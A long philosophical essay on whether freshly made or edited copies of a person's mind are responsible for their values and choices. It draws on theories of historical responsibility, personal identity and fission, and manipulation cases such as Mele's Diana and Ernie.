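McKenna finds his proposal very appealing but admits that it has a drawback. Many people may never get a real opportunity to assess the values they act on. Others get the opportunity but know so little that their best efforts produce a character they couldn't reasonably have expected. A condition strict enough to exclude instant agents may therefore exclude many ordinary people too. In later work he suggested a more modest condition, which requires only that an agent have a history in which nothing happened to defeat her responsibility. This would still exclude an agent at the first moment of its life, but it looks open to the complaint about glancing at a clock.

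### Haji's hybrid view and Mele's agnosticism

Ishtiyaque Haji rejects McKenna's conclusion. Haji thinks an agent can be responsible without a past, but that anyone who has a past must have one of a certain sort to be responsible. He calls this view a hybrid because it treats instant agents as a structural theorist would and people with pasts as a historical theorist would. Mele still counts it as a historical theory. Unlike Mele, Haji also offers an account of how human beings develop into responsible agents.

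The hybrid view needs care when an instant agent makes its second decision, because the agent then has a past, though one that contains a single decision. If the right sort of past required the agent to have formed its own values gradually, it could be responsible for its first decision at nine o'clock but not for its second at five past, although nothing had happened to it in between. To avoid this, defenders of the view have to accept that five minutes without interference is a good enough past. Their verdicts on instant agents would then be the ones that a negative condition allows.

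Mele's own condition allows instant agents to be responsible for their first actions, but he doesn't claim that they are. He took no position on minutelings in 2019, and in the 2025 paper he reports that he doesn't lean either way. In 2019 he raised the idea that someone who isn't responsible for any part of the internal condition she acts from lacks "full-blown" responsibility for the action. He rejects the stronger claim that she would have no responsibility at all, because then no child could ever begin to be responsible for anything. If the weaker idea is right, an instant agent might deserve some credit or blame for its first actions, but less than a psychologically identical agent who had grown up.

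Mele also suggests that he and some of his readers have no clear intuitions here because stories about instant agents jarringly combine the first action for which someone is responsible with extreme adult behaviour, such as a gruesome murder. In ordinary life, that first action is something small, like helping a playmate find his shoes.

This may be part of the explanation, but Mele's imagined being with the psychology of a kind little boy suggests it isn't all of it. The boy does something kind for a playmate, the sort of act for which a child might first be responsible, and nothing extreme happens. If the jarring combination were the whole problem, this case should be easier, yet Mele is as undecided about the boy as about the adults. Perhaps we judge whether a kindness is a person's own by what else that person has done, and the boy has done nothing else.

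### The fresh copy's first decision

Suppose a technician reads out the arms manufacturer's offer as the new copy wakes, and she refuses it before looking around the room or learning that she is a copy. Suppose too that she is a new agent whose history begins when she wakes. Structural theorists count the refusal as her own, but historical theorists disagree among themselves about whether it is.

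On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, she isn't responsible for refusing, because she hasn't gone through the earlier process of taking responsibility that the theory requires. She believes that her actions have effects and that people may properly thank or resent her. She could cite evidence for this, since she seems to remember patients thanking her and colleagues blaming her for mistakes. If evidence is whatever now supports a belief, she has nearly as much as Ines. Fischer and Ravizza's discussion of Mary suggests that she could make up for the missing process quickly. If she learned that she was a copy, thought about it and decided to stand by her own way of reasoning, she might be responsible for refusing a second offer that afternoon.

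How much she would then own depends on what counts as her mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza think that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose crucial inputs somebody has implanted, but they say they have no worked-out theory for telling mechanisms apart. We can contrast Mary's implanted outlook with the rest of her, but everything in the copy arrived together, so either all of the copy's reasoning is ordinary or none of it is.

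McKenna's opportunity condition also counts against the first refusal, because the copy has had no time to shape her values. Whether she can meet the condition later depends on how firmly she holds those values. Ann* had her opportunity while growing up, before her devotion to philosophy had set. If the copy could give up her pacifism with effort, she gets a similar opportunity in the following months, whether or not she uses it. But if she wakes with pacifism that she can't shed, any opportunity to reflect on it comes too late to change it, as Beth's did. She might then never act on it freely, although Ines, whose pacifism is equally firm, is free because she had her chance earlier.

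On Haji's view, the copy can be responsible for the first refusal because she has no past that could undermine her responsibility. But she believes many false things about herself, and ignorance can excuse people. Haji and his co-author Stefaan Cuypers have answered this worry about instant agents in general by requiring only that the action not depend on objectionable false beliefs. The copy meets this requirement if she refuses because weapons kill people. If she refuses because she thinks she has spent years treating the wounded, her refusal depends on a false belief of this kind and may be harder to credit to her, even though she would have refused for the other reason anyway.

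Mele's negative condition is consistent with Haji's verdict but does not imply it, and Mele leaves the question open. His argument about Athena helps the copy only if she can give up her pacifism immediately. If the weaker idea he suggested in 2019 is correct, she has at most reduced responsibility for refusing.

The verdicts of Fischer and Ravizza and of McKenna count against the copy's autonomy as well, because they depend on how she acquired her springs of action. Haji's permission doesn't show that she refuses autonomously.

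The unfavourable verdicts all depend on the assumption that the copy's past begins when she wakes. If Ines's twenty years were also the copy's, she would have taken responsibility for her reasoning long ago and had every opportunity to shape her values. The refusal would not be her first decision either. She would have performed her first action many years before the technicians made her, as Mele says of a minuteling that is the same person as its source.

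## Whether the original's history counts as the copy's

There is a good argument that Ines's twenty years are part of the copy's own past. The copy is a pacifist only because Ines treated the wounded, read the defences of just war and found them unconvincing. If a colleague had talked Ines out of pacifism in the fifteenth year, the laboratory would have recorded a different conviction and the copy would have woken with that one. The copy's pacifism therefore depends, through Ines, on the reasons for it, whereas a conviction that a hypnotist picks for his own purposes does not. The copy also has the standards by which Ines judged those reasons, and apparent memories of judging them. Historical theorists want a person's values to have come through her own scrutiny, and the copy's pacifism has come through the same scrutiny that she would have given it.

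But Ines did the scrutinising, so it matters whether she and the copy are two people. Mele credits this question to Evan Jones, who raised it about minutelings, short-lived beings with copied psychologies. Mele answers that a minuteling and its source are two people, but he offers no argument for this.

### If bodies make the person

The biological view of personal identity holds that we are human animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) formulates it as the view that a person is the same individual as something that exists at another time if and only if the two are continuous as organisms. On this view, a recording can't carry Ines into a new body, so the fresh copy is someone else, and the copy's past is that of its own body. If technicians assembled that body this morning, the copy has no past. If they grew it unconscious for years, as they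 do for minutelings, the copy has existed for years, since an organism can exist before it has a mind. But the copy made no decisions in those years, so they can't help to make a value her own.

Suppose the laboratory gives Omar both Ines's values and her memories. Matheson thinks the man who wakes is not Omar in the sense that matters for responsibility. On the biological view, he is still Omar, a soldier who now seems to remember a career in medicine. His soldiering is still part of his past, so the reversal happened to him and NFMR can apply to what he does next.

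Most people balk at the biological view when they imagine a transplant. Surgeons move a woman's cerebrum into another body, and the recipient wakes with all her memories, plans and character traits, while her old body stays alive without thinking. The biological view implies that she is still in the old body and that the recipient is mistaken about their own identity, though it is natural to say that she went with her cerebrum. Eric Olson, one of the view's main defenders, replies that our practical concerns may follow a person's psychology even where identity does not. If so, someone can deny that the copy is Ines without having settled whether Ines's history counts as the copy's.

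Philosophers are divided on this. Effingham (2022), in *Fission theories of Original Guilt*, cites a 2020 survey in which 44 per cent of philosophers accepted a psychological theory of personal identity and 40 per cent accepted some alternative.

### Remembering what someone did

The psychological theory goes back to John Locke, who thought that a person extends as far into the past as her consciousness does, which most readers take to mean as far as she can remember. Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that a person can remember only her own experiences, so memory can show her who she was but can't make her that person. The objection is especially pressing for the copy, because we can't say that she *remembers* arguing with Ines's colleagues until we have decided whether she was there.

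Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit avoided the problem with a broader notion, quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and it caused her apparent memory in the right sort of way. Ordinary memories are the quasi-memories of people who had the experience themselves. So the copy can quasi-remember the hospital whether or not she is the same person as the original, provided that a recording is the right sort of cause. If the laboratory gave an edited copy a false memory of a ruined town, she wouldn't quasi-remember it, because nobody had that experience.

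Shoemaker and Parfit used quasi-memory to define personal identity, but we can extend it to deliberation. When the copy recalls rejecting an argument, she can correctly conclude that someone rejected it by standards she now holds, and that her conviction comes from that rejection. She can't conclude that she rejected it herself. Quasi-memory gives her good grounds for trusting her pacifism, but it doesn't settle whether the history behind it is hers.

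Having one quasi-memory implanted in you, such as somebody else's memory of walking in Antarctica, wouldn't make you that person. Parfit's version of the psychological criterion therefore requires overlapping chains of many connections, including intentions, beliefs, desires and traits of character, and requires that only one person at a time has them. The second requirement is there because of a case known as fission, in which a surgeon transplants each half of a man's brain into a different one of his triplet brothers and both survivors wake with his psychology. They can't both be him, because they are not each other, and neither has a better claim to be him. Defenders of the criterion conclude that continuity preserves identity only when it does not branch.

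In case A, psychological continuity branches because Ines goes on living after the recording. A strict ban on branching would imply that neither the copy nor the woman from the scanner is Ines, which is absurd. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, states a milder version, on which continuity is enough for identity unless there is an equally good candidate. The woman from the scanner has Ines's brain as well as her psychology, so she is Ines and the copy is somebody new.

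If the scan had killed Ines, however, no one else would have had a claim to be her. On a version of the theory that accepts a machine as the right sort of cause, the copy would be Ines, and the twenty years of argument would be part of her own history. Whether the copy formed her own pacifism would then depend on whether the original survived the scan. Bernard Williams held that whether someone is identical with an earlier person can depend only on facts about those two and the relations between them, and Noonan notes that the ban on branching violates this principle. The ban looks even worse as part of a test for owning a value, since the copy's mind and the way she got it are the same whether or not the original survives.

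Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) describes a world in which copying happens without branching. Every night, machines scan each sleeping human being, vaporise the body and replace it with a replica made of different matter. Walker expects most people, on learning this, to conclude that they have existed for years, rather than that they came into being last night and have no duty to look after their predecessors' children. He aims the example at the view that a person can't outlast her body, but it applies to values too. In that world, Ines's twenty years of thinking about war are spread over some seven thousand bodies, none of which lasted more than a day. It would be very odd to infer that nobody there had ever formed a conviction slowly. Anyone who agrees has accepted that copying can carry a history forward, at least when it leaves no original behind.

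### Two people with one past

David Lewis thought that people can branch without losing their pasts. On his multiple occupancy view, which Noonan defends against ethical objections, the man whose brain the surgeon divides was always two people, who occupied the same place until the operation. If this applies to recordings, the copy inherits nothing from the original, because she was in the hospital herself, and both of them concluded there that killing in war is always wrong. Noonan explains that before such a split neither person can single herself out with the word "I", and each can think only of "us".

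Effingham concludes that if one of the people who share an earlier life steals from the charity box, they all do, so everyone who emerges from the split is responsible for the theft. He treats duplication by a faulty teletransporter as a split, much like case A. The drawback of this view is that the number of people who were in the hospital last year depends partly on what the laboratory does next year. For example, if the laboratory makes a thousand copies of Ines, a thousand and one people became pacifists together.

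A stage theorist need not say that more than one person was present before the copying. On this view, each person is a momentary stage, and she was a doctor if the right relation connects her to an earlier stage that was one. Unlike identity, this relation can connect one earlier stage to several later ones, so Ines and her copy can both truly say that they treated the wounded. Theodore Sider's *Asymmetric Personal Identity* suggests that personal identity may run in only one direction, which would suit the copy even better. Sider describes a man named Mitty who fights crime at night and by day has no idea that he does. He judges that the night-time Mitty was the daytime Mitty, although the daytime Mitty will not be the night-time one. If personal identity can work this way, the copy may have been Ines even if Ines will not be the copy.

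Walker defends branching by distinguishing types from tokens. *Hamlet* is one play, a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. He thinks several bodies can likewise be tokens of one person. The fresh copy would then be the same person as Ines by type but a different person by token. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020) applies his defence of branching to legal and moral responsibility, and Effingham reports that Walker explicitly holds successors responsible for what the earlier person did. One of Walker's earlier examples shows why someone might want to hold them responsible. McCoy murders Hatfield and steps into a replicating machine, and the man who steps out points out that he was born after the crime. Accepting this excuse would lead to many more murders. But if the copy is responsible for Ines's wrongdoing, it is hard to see why the thinking behind Ines's values should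 not also count as the copy's.

The comparison with *Hamlet* also reveals a weakness in this defence, since a paperback printed last year isn't four centuries old even though the play is. If Ines is a type, the type has a twenty-year history only because one of its tokens lived through those years. Historical theorists care about who assessed the value, and types don't assess anything. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that a mind can be uploaded to a computer only if it is an abstract object, which could have as many instances as a book has copies. He adds that this view is incompatible with the leading theories of personal identity, which treat a mind as a concrete particular.

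### Inheritance without identity

Someone who is sure that the copy was never Ines can still count Ines's past as the copy's, if something other than identity carries it over. Parfit's fission case suggests how. A surgeon divides a man's brain, and two people wake up. The man can't be both of them, so he does not survive. Yet his prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, since two people will remember his life and carry out his plans. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity or connectedness, which he called Relation R, rather than identity. Any number of people can have this relation to the same person at once, and the copy has it to Ines in full.

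Parfit was officially undecided about whether our practical attitudes should then rest on Relation R or lose their justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the first option as more plausible. Andrew Khoury and Benjamin Matheson have argued that blameworthiness depends on psychological connectedness and can fade as a person changes, even though she remains the same person. Suppose Ines once harmed a patient through carelessness. If connectedness is enough, the copy could deserve blame for it, and by the same reasoning the copy could count as having thought her way to pacifism.

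Common sense is against counting the original's history as the copy's. Noonan calls it a platitude of our ethical thought that only the person who did something merits punishment or reward for it. Sebo, in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, accepts this for direct responsibility but argues that we hold people responsible in several other ways. In one of his examples, twins with the same beliefs, desires and habits both drive home drunk on the same night, and one of them kills a child. The second twin isn't to blame for the death, but his family can fairly ask him what it shows about him, since only luck kept him from doing the same. On the day the copy wakes, people could criticise her in this way for Ines's conduct. But the family is criticising the second twin's present character, and the first twin's crime is only evidence of that character. The second twin doesn't acquire the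 first's past, so this sort of criticism can't give the copy a history either.

Sebo also describes people who discover that the money they inherited came from their parents' drug sales. They may have a duty to give it up, although they sold no drugs themselves. The copy has likewise benefited from Ines's efforts, so it may owe somebody something. But an heir can owe something on a fortune without having earned it, and historical theorists are asking whether the copy earned its values.

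Sebo's central supposition gives the copy more help. He argues that even if each of us became a new agent every few seconds, we would still be answerable for most of our pasts, because the successive agents share intentions, dispositions and benefits. On that supposition, roughly a hundred million short-lived agents, rather than Ines, together spent twenty years thinking about pacifism. Each took over from the one before, and the latest received the conviction ready-made, as the copy did. Sebo is concerned with the stages of a single life, in which the agents also share a body. Still, anyone who takes the supposition seriously needs to explain why a value would lose its history when a recording passes it on but not when a brain does.

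Otsuka (2017), in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, offers an explanation of that kind, although he is writing about which future experiences it makes sense to anticipate. If surgeons divide your brain between two bodies, he thinks, you cease to exist but turn into two other people, as a dividing amoeba turns into two others. If a machine scans you, vaporises you and builds two replicas out of new matter, you turn into nobody and two strangers replace you. This is because a working part of your brain continues in each survivor of the division, while no part of you continues in a replica. Otsuka concludes that you should dread the torture of someone who will have half your brain much as you would dread your own, but not the torture of your replica. And if you heard that your replica was about to spend an evening with a film star you had always longed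 for, you would feel envy, not anticipation.

Otsuka's distinction, applied to the past, gives an argument for the inheritance view. Suppose that surgeons divide Ines's brain. On his account, both survivors are new people, a few seconds old. A strict positive condition would imply that neither owns her pacifism, although each has half of the brain in which it developed. Few people will believe that. Anyone who rejects it accepts that a value's history can pass from one person to another, and disagrees with a defender of the copy only about whether this requires living tissue.

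Tissue may well matter for dread, because we dread pain that will happen to this very subject. It less obviously matters for values. Otsuka grants that, in a sense, a part of you, your psychology, continues in your replica and enables him to carry on with your life much as you would have. He sets this aside because a psychology consists of events and processes, whereas a brain is a thing. But a conviction and the reasons behind it belong to a psychology, and the recording preserved them. One could still insist that a history of thinking requires a thinker, and that no part of the copy was ever in the hospital.

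### Ann's past and Beth's values

An explanation of why Ines's past counts as the copy's must not also imply that Ann's past counts as Beth's. Beth has Ann's values, but hardly anyone thinks that Ann's years of work make them Beth's own. In a similar story by Mele, Art worked on his character through many selfless actions, until he became psychologically unable to refuse a homeless child's reasonable request for help. Bart had made himself into a selfish jerk who enjoyed humiliating homeless people. Last night somebody erased Bart's values and gave him Art's, and this morning each man helps a child. Mele uses the pair against Frankfurt, whose view implies that if one of them is responsible for helping, so is the other. The story is equally a problem for a simple theory of inheritance. Bart's kindness goes back to Art's efforts just as the copy's pacifism goes back to Ines's, yet Bart doesn't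 seem to deserve credit for those efforts.

The case for the copy began with causal dependence, but that is not enough. Beth's devotion to philosophy also depends on Ann, because the psychologists would have found a different ranking of values if Ann had grown tired of the subject.

Memory separates Beth's case from the copy's a little better. Beth has no quasi-memories of what Ann gave up or why, so she can't go back over Ann's reasons as the copy can go back over Ines's. If the brainwashers had also given her Ann's memories of choosing work over parties, she would understand her new devotion better, but she would still remember her own reasons for living differently. The extra memories would make her more like Ann without making the devotion any more her own.

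Unlike Beth, the copy received her whole psychology from one source. She judges pacifism by the standards Ines used and quasi-remembers Ines using them. This suggests a principle that goes beyond Mele and Parfit. A value's history passes to a new holder only if she also receives the point of view from which the earlier holder assessed it and had no point of view of her own before. The fresh copy meets both conditions, while Beth, Bart and Omar fail the second.

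A sceptic will suspect that only the second requirement matters. Beth had values to lose, so a negative condition can explain what went wrong without mentioning inheritance. The two explanations give different results for a new mind that a laboratory builds from several recordings, taking its pacifism from Ines, its memories from a sailor and its habits of reasoning from a judge. Nobody lost anything when this composite was made, so a negative condition counts her pacifism as her own. On the principle above, though, Ines's history doesn't count as hers, because she neither judges as Ines did nor remembers the judging. If the composite's pacifism seems less her own than the fresh copy's does, the sceptic's explanation is incomplete. That reaction is probably weaker than the one most people have to Beth, and anyone who sees no difference between the composite and the copy has little reason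 to think that a copy inherits its original's history.

Even if the principle is right, it does not satisfy every positive condition. Fischer and Ravizza require a person's view of herself as a responsible agent to rest on her evidence, and they might accept Ines's experience, which the copy quasi-remembers, as such evidence. McKenna requires the agent to have had an opportunity to shape her values. If the copy is a different person from Ines, she did not have Ines's opportunity, just as a daughter did not have the chance to turn down a job because her mother was once offered it. To meet McKenna's condition, the copy must have been present when Ines had that opportunity, as she was if Lewis or the stage theorist is right.

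### What an edited copy inherits

If the copy has Ines's past, she has all of it, including any parts that undermine her claim to her values. Suppose the laboratory records Beth after the brainwashing and makes a faithful copy. If the copy doesn't inherit Beth's past, she is a new agent whom nobody has brainwashed, so under a negative condition her devotion to philosophy is her own. If she does inherit it, the dean and his brainwashers are part of her past, and her devotion is no more her own than Beth's is.

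Inheriting the original's history makes an even greater difference for Ines's edited copy. NFMR, Mele's condition on responsibility after manipulation, did not apply to the copy when she was treated as a new agent. If Ines's past is the copy's own, then for years the copy's values ruled out even wanting to work for an arms manufacturer, and she was responsible for having those values. The laboratory then changed them overnight. Mele wrote the condition for people who go on living while someone alters their values, and he doesn't extend it to a copy made from a recording. But the extension is natural, and under it the edit counts as a radical reversal.

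Whether she then meets the whole condition depends on how much of Ines's character the laboratory left in place. Under NFMR, she is excused for accepting the job if her militarism is so strong that she can't refuse, in the way that Luther could not recant. If she can refuse, she is excused only if that ability comes wholly from implanted values. Ines's love of medicine and horror of wounds are not implanted on this view, and they might be what would enable her to refuse. In that case she is not excused, although the laboratory interfered with her. Replacing a single conviction might not always transform a whole system of values, but in Ines's case it probably does, since she built so much of her life around this one.

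Inheritance also removes an anomaly in NFMR. NFMR excused Sally, the kind woman psychologists turned into a killer for a day, but not the new woman they made from an edited recording of her. If Sally's long effort to become kind is also part of the new woman's past, NFMR can excuse them both. Readers who thought the two women deserved the same treatment have some reason to accept inheritance.

But the protection weakens as the editing increases. If the laboratory changes one conviction, nearly all of the copy's psychological connections to Ines remain. If it also changes the copy's character, plans and most of her memories, few of them do, and at some point Ines's past stops being the copy's. The copy then has no earlier values for the laboratory to have reversed, so NFMR would not excuse the copy that the laboratory had altered most. A defender of inheritance can answer that by this stage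 the laboratory is designing somebody new rather than distorting Ines's values, and that any objection to designing a person has to rest on something other than what that person lost.

NFMR also excuses only people who did not consent to the change. If Ines consented to the edit before the scan, and her past counts as the copy's, the copy consented to it too.

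## Whether making a copy amounts to manipulating it

Mele's condition mentions consent because the people in his stories suffer something that nobody should do to them without asking. It isn't obvious that copying someone also requires consent. Stories about manipulation don't settle this, because their victims usually suffer several things at once. *Brain interventions, moral responsibility and control over one's mental life* (De Marco 2019) describes the usual victim as someone whose manipulators implant new pro-attitudes and delete the competing ones. Beth's dean did both, but he also meant to change how she lived and didn't ask her, so his aim and her lack of consent may matter too.

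The three cases combine the four features in different ways:

| | Bypassing | Deletion of earlier values | Maker's intention to steer | Lack of consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (fresh copy) | Only if someone can bypass a capacity that does not yet exist | No | Depends on why the laboratory copied Ines | The copy could not consent, though Ines may have |
| Case B (Omar) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the laboratory wanted a pacifist | Yes |
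| Case C (edited copy) | As in case A | From the recording, but not from the copy | Yes | The copy could not consent, and Ines may not have agreed to the edit |

Omar has all four, as Beth does. The only clear difference between the edited copy and the fresh copy is the maker's intention, though what Ines agreed to may also differ. So if editing a copy manipulates her and merely making one doesn't, the explanation probably has to come from the last two columns.

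### Implanting and deleting

De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, asks whether a state that altered offenders' brains without their consent would make them less free. He begins with Mele's example of two fathers. Pat used to feel guilty about being a mediocre father, so he spent years making himself a better one. His parental values are now so strong that he can't help making certain sacrifices, and he takes out a large loan to pay for his daughter's first year at an expensive college. Paul is a mediocre father who has long been content with his selfish values. While he sleeps, scientists implant much of Pat's ranking of values and erase whatever competes with it. In the morning Paul is surprised to find that he cares more about his daughter's college than about the new car he wanted. He concludes that he has grown tired of being selfish, and he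 takes out the loan. De Marco judges that Pat decides freely and Paul doesn't.

Bypassing is part of De Marco's explanation, but the change must also be significant, because bad digestion can affect a person's attention, and so her decision, without making the decision unfree. The significance of a change might depend on how many attitudes it affects, how central they are, or how hard they are for the person to resist or revise.

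All these measures compare a person with what she was like before, but a new copy didn't exist before. We could say that she underwent the greatest possible change, from no values to a complete set, or that she underwent no change. Either answer stretches a measure that De Marco designed for people who already exist.

Deletion matters because it took away the standards by which Paul would have objected. In another of De Marco's examples, manipulators give Judith a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane but leave the rest of her mind alone. She may still act on the desire, but she can judge it by her own standards and may well reject it. De Marco calls Judith's manipulation local and Paul's more global.

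Suppose the laboratory removes Omar's attachment to soldiering and puts nothing in its place, and over the next year he becomes a pacifist through reading and argument. He has suffered a serious loss, and with his old values he might never have listened to those arguments. But this pacifism is much more plausibly his own than the pacifism he woke with in case B.

The fresh copy is the reverse, since the laboratory neither implants nor deletes anything. Like Paul, she can judge her new value only by standards that came with it, but she has lost no others. The edited copy looks more like Judith, because the copy also has attitudes that count against her militarism. If she comes to reject it, she will do so on the basis of Ines's love of medicine and horror of wounds, which nobody chose in order to make her a militarist.

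### The same values with no manipulator

Xiaofei Liu describes a case, which De Marco discusses at length, in which a man called Plum grows up among radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed or controls the machine, so nobody is manipulating him. The signals shape his character, his reasoning and his values, yet he thinks much as other people do and responds to reasons normally. He plans to kill a man called White, and does so. Plum may seem no freer than people who have been manipulated, so philosophers often use such cases to argue against the idea that a manipulator is what makes those people unfree.

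Liu disagrees. He sees no relevant difference between Plum and an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything, so he thinks compatibilists should hold Plum responsible. He also thinks the case creates a dilemma for anyone who appeals to bypassing. They would have to either excuse everybody in such a world along with Plum, or hold him responsible and the victims of manipulators too.

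De Marco replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals did to him. If they overturned, in one night, a system of values that had ruled out even wanting to kill White, then Mele's condition excuses him, but it doesn't excuse ordinary people, who haven't undergone anything like that. If the signals only prompted him to see his situation in a certain light, as a friend's provoking remark might, then he is responsible. He would be equally responsible if somebody had sent the signals on purpose, which isn't hard to accept. Many cases lie between these two, and De Marco suggests that responsibility may shrink gradually as the change becomes more severe.

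A similar accident could produce the edited copy, if a storage fault happened to turn the pacifism in Ines's recording into militarism without anyone at the laboratory touching it. The woman who wakes would have exactly the mind that the edited copy has in case C, and only the maker's intention would be missing. It is hard to see why that would make her militarism any more her own. She still remembers the wounded, and neither she nor Ines ever thought her way to admiring war. The problem seems to be that the value doesn't fit the rest of what she inherited. Matheson's ideal narrator would notice this, and Christman's reflection would probably bring it out, whether a technician or a fault put the value there. Anyone who thinks the deliberate edit is worse for her autonomy has to explain how an intention can matter when it leaves no trace in the resulting mind.

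### Diana and Ernie

The best-known reason to think that making a copy can amount to manipulating it is a story of Mele's. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, class it as a case of original design, in which someone settles what an agent will be like before the agent exists. This differs from mid-life manipulation, such as Beth's or Omar's, in which someone alters an existing agent.

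Diana is a goddess in a deterministic world. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out from the state of the universe and the laws of nature how to build a zygote in a woman named Mary so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie has an ordinary childhood and excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides a certain action is best, and performs it, just as Diana foresaw. Bernie is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the usual way.

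The zygote argument against compatibilism goes as follows:

1. Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. No difference between Ernie and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, such as Bernie, bears on freedom or responsibility.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world acts freely or is responsible for anything.

A compatibilist has to reject one of the premises. One who holds that Ernie is free and responsible gives a hard-line reply, while one who finds a relevant difference between him and Bernie gives a soft-line reply. McKenna gives a hard-line reply to a similar argument, starting with someone like Bernie. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that such a man is responsible, and that if Ernie doesn't differ from him in any relevant way, she has no decisive reason to deny that Ernie is responsible either.

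Bypassing doesn't help the soft-line reply, because Diana finishes her work before Ernie has any judgement to bypass, and his judgement then works normally for the rest of his life. Mele has argued that Ernie may be responsible even though Sally, whose values psychologists replaced overnight, is not. Fischer suggests that our unease about Ernie is a response to his lack of autonomy, which Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't require. If Fischer is right, the story matters more to the question about copies, which concerns autonomy, than to the question Mele wrote it to address.

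A copier resembles Diana in some ways. Both create a new agent and determine her starting point, and neither deletes any values she already had. In case C the laboratory may even have the same kind of aim as Diana, if it wants a doctor who will accept the arms manufacturer's job.

But Ernie acquires his values over thirty years, partly through his own choices, whereas the copy has hers as soon as she exists. This counts against the copy if she is a new agent. In her favour, her pacifism comes from Ines's life rather than the laboratory's plan. Diana chose every detail of the zygote to bring about one event, while the laboratory in case A copied a mind whose details Ines had settled for her own reasons. This difference is smaller if the laboratory searched thousands of recordings for someone who would refuse a certain job and chose Ines for that reason. It would then have selected a whole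 mind for the sake of one action, though it designed none of it.

Diana also knows what Ernie will do, which no real laboratory could know about a person. Copying might supply some of this foresight. The laboratory could wake one copy, make her the offer, see her refuse, and then wake a second copy from the same recording in an identical room. If a copy's behavior depends only on her mind and her surroundings, the second will refuse too. A laboratory that kept editing and testing copies until one accepted, and then released that version, would be doing by trial and error much of what Diana does by calculation.

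### Whether the manipulator's part makes the difference

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) examines several attempts to distinguish Ernie from Bernie by Diana's role. Gideon Yaffe compares two men who undergo the same confinement and conditioning. A captor raises one of them in a dark room to make him docile and harmless to a monarch, while the other is confined by sheer misfortune. The captor watches how his victim develops and would correct him if he began to turn out differently. No one would correct the other man, so the captor's victim has fewer lives open to him. A laboratory might treat a copy as the captor does, for instance by restoring her from the recording whenever she began to doubt pacifism.

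The difficulty is that Sally seems no more responsible for killing George if the psychologists who changed her died as soon as they had finished. A laboratory that stands ready to reset a copy threatens the copy's autonomy, but that is an objection to the supervision, and it leaves open whether the copying was itself a kind of manipulation.

Robyn Repko Waller holds that, even without supervision, a person deserves less praise or blame for an action if somebody else effectively intended it, intervened to bring it about, and did so without the person having arranged it. Ernie meets these conditions and Bernie doesn't. But someone who eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it also meets them. Waller can say that the friend reduces the person's responsibility only very slightly, but De Marco and Cyr object that her view then can't explain why Ernie's responsibility seems to be reduced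 so much more.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look instead for the causal source of an action, meaning the earlier cause with the most dependable connection to it. They imagine that Ernie has made his decision when he gets a text message from his sister, who has just landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets what he was going to do. His decision would then have failed to produce the action, but Diana would have foreseen the message and built the zygote differently so that he still acted. The action therefore depends more reliably on her decision than on his, and its source is in Diana. An ordinary laboratory doesn't control a copy in this way. The copy's own decision is a far better guide to whether she will turn down a job next year than the laboratory's decision to make her, so on this account she is normally the source of her actions.

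De Marco and Cyr test these views with accidents. In one, the psychologists mean to turn a woman called Hallie into a killer, but they have the wrong address and change Sally instead, and Sally murders George. Nobody intended her to kill him, yet she seems no more responsible than in the original story. In another, a beginner in neurosurgery tries to make a kind woman named Nelida into a murderer and succeeds by luck. His later patients die or wake up with strange traits. Because he had so little control over the result, Nelida's own decision predicts the killing better than his intention does, so Deery and Nahmias's account makes her its source. Yet few people who excuse Sally will want to blame Nelida.

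In one pair of cases, a driver named Mac is carrying a machine that can alter people's values. His truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal reaches Claudia, who is asleep on a bus in the next lane. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In the first version, Mac has never heard of Claudia. In the second, she was his next intended victim, so when he learns what has happened he does nothing and waits. The signal affects her in the same way both times, but Deery and Nahmias's account may make Claudia the source of the killing in the first version and Mac in the second.

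The same mistake could happen in case C. Suppose the laboratory means to put militarism into a stranger's recording, but a technician loads Ines's by accident. Nobody meant to make the woman who wakes. It would be strange if the accident gave her a stronger claim to her militarism than she would have had if the laboratory had chosen Ines's recording deliberately.

De Marco and Cyr think that every existing view has to accept some result that seems wrong, and they do not conclude that the manipulator-focused approach is hopeless. Views that appeal to bypassing can't explain what is wrong in Ernie's case, and views that appeal to a manipulator can't explain what is wrong when natural forces transform people. Bypassing is enough to explain Omar's case. The choice between the views matters for the edited copy, and the accidental versions of her case suggest that most of what troubles us about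 her values would remain if nobody had planned them.

### Being subject to somebody else's will

Being planned by somebody may still be bad for the edited copy. Garnett argues in *Freedom and Indoctrination* that victims of manipulation lack what he calls social autonomy, the valuable freedom of not being subject to foreign wills. Slaves and cult members have too little of it, and their lives go worse as a result. Garnett doesn't think moral responsibility requires social autonomy, so he can say that Ernie may fairly be praised and blamed and still not be fully free.

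We constantly get each other to do things, usually without subjecting anyone to a foreign will. On Garnett's account, another person's will is not foreign to you if you can understand what she is trying to get you to do and by what means, and would not repudiate her intention if you knew of it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is therefore not subject to a foreign will. Rational persuasion seldom subjects us to one either, because most of us welcome attempts to persuade us with good reasons. But a believer who cares more about keeping her faith than about evidence is subject to a foreign will if someone forces her to listen to arguments for atheism, however good they are.

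Garnett adds that the failure to repudiate must not itself result from subjection to a foreign will. This condition excludes the copy whom Christman's test could not. Her makers gave her both militarism and approval of having been edited. Because the laboratory produced her gratitude, that gratitude can't show that the laboratory's will is her own. Garnett reaches this result by considering where the gratitude came from, which a theory limited to the copy's present mind couldn't do.

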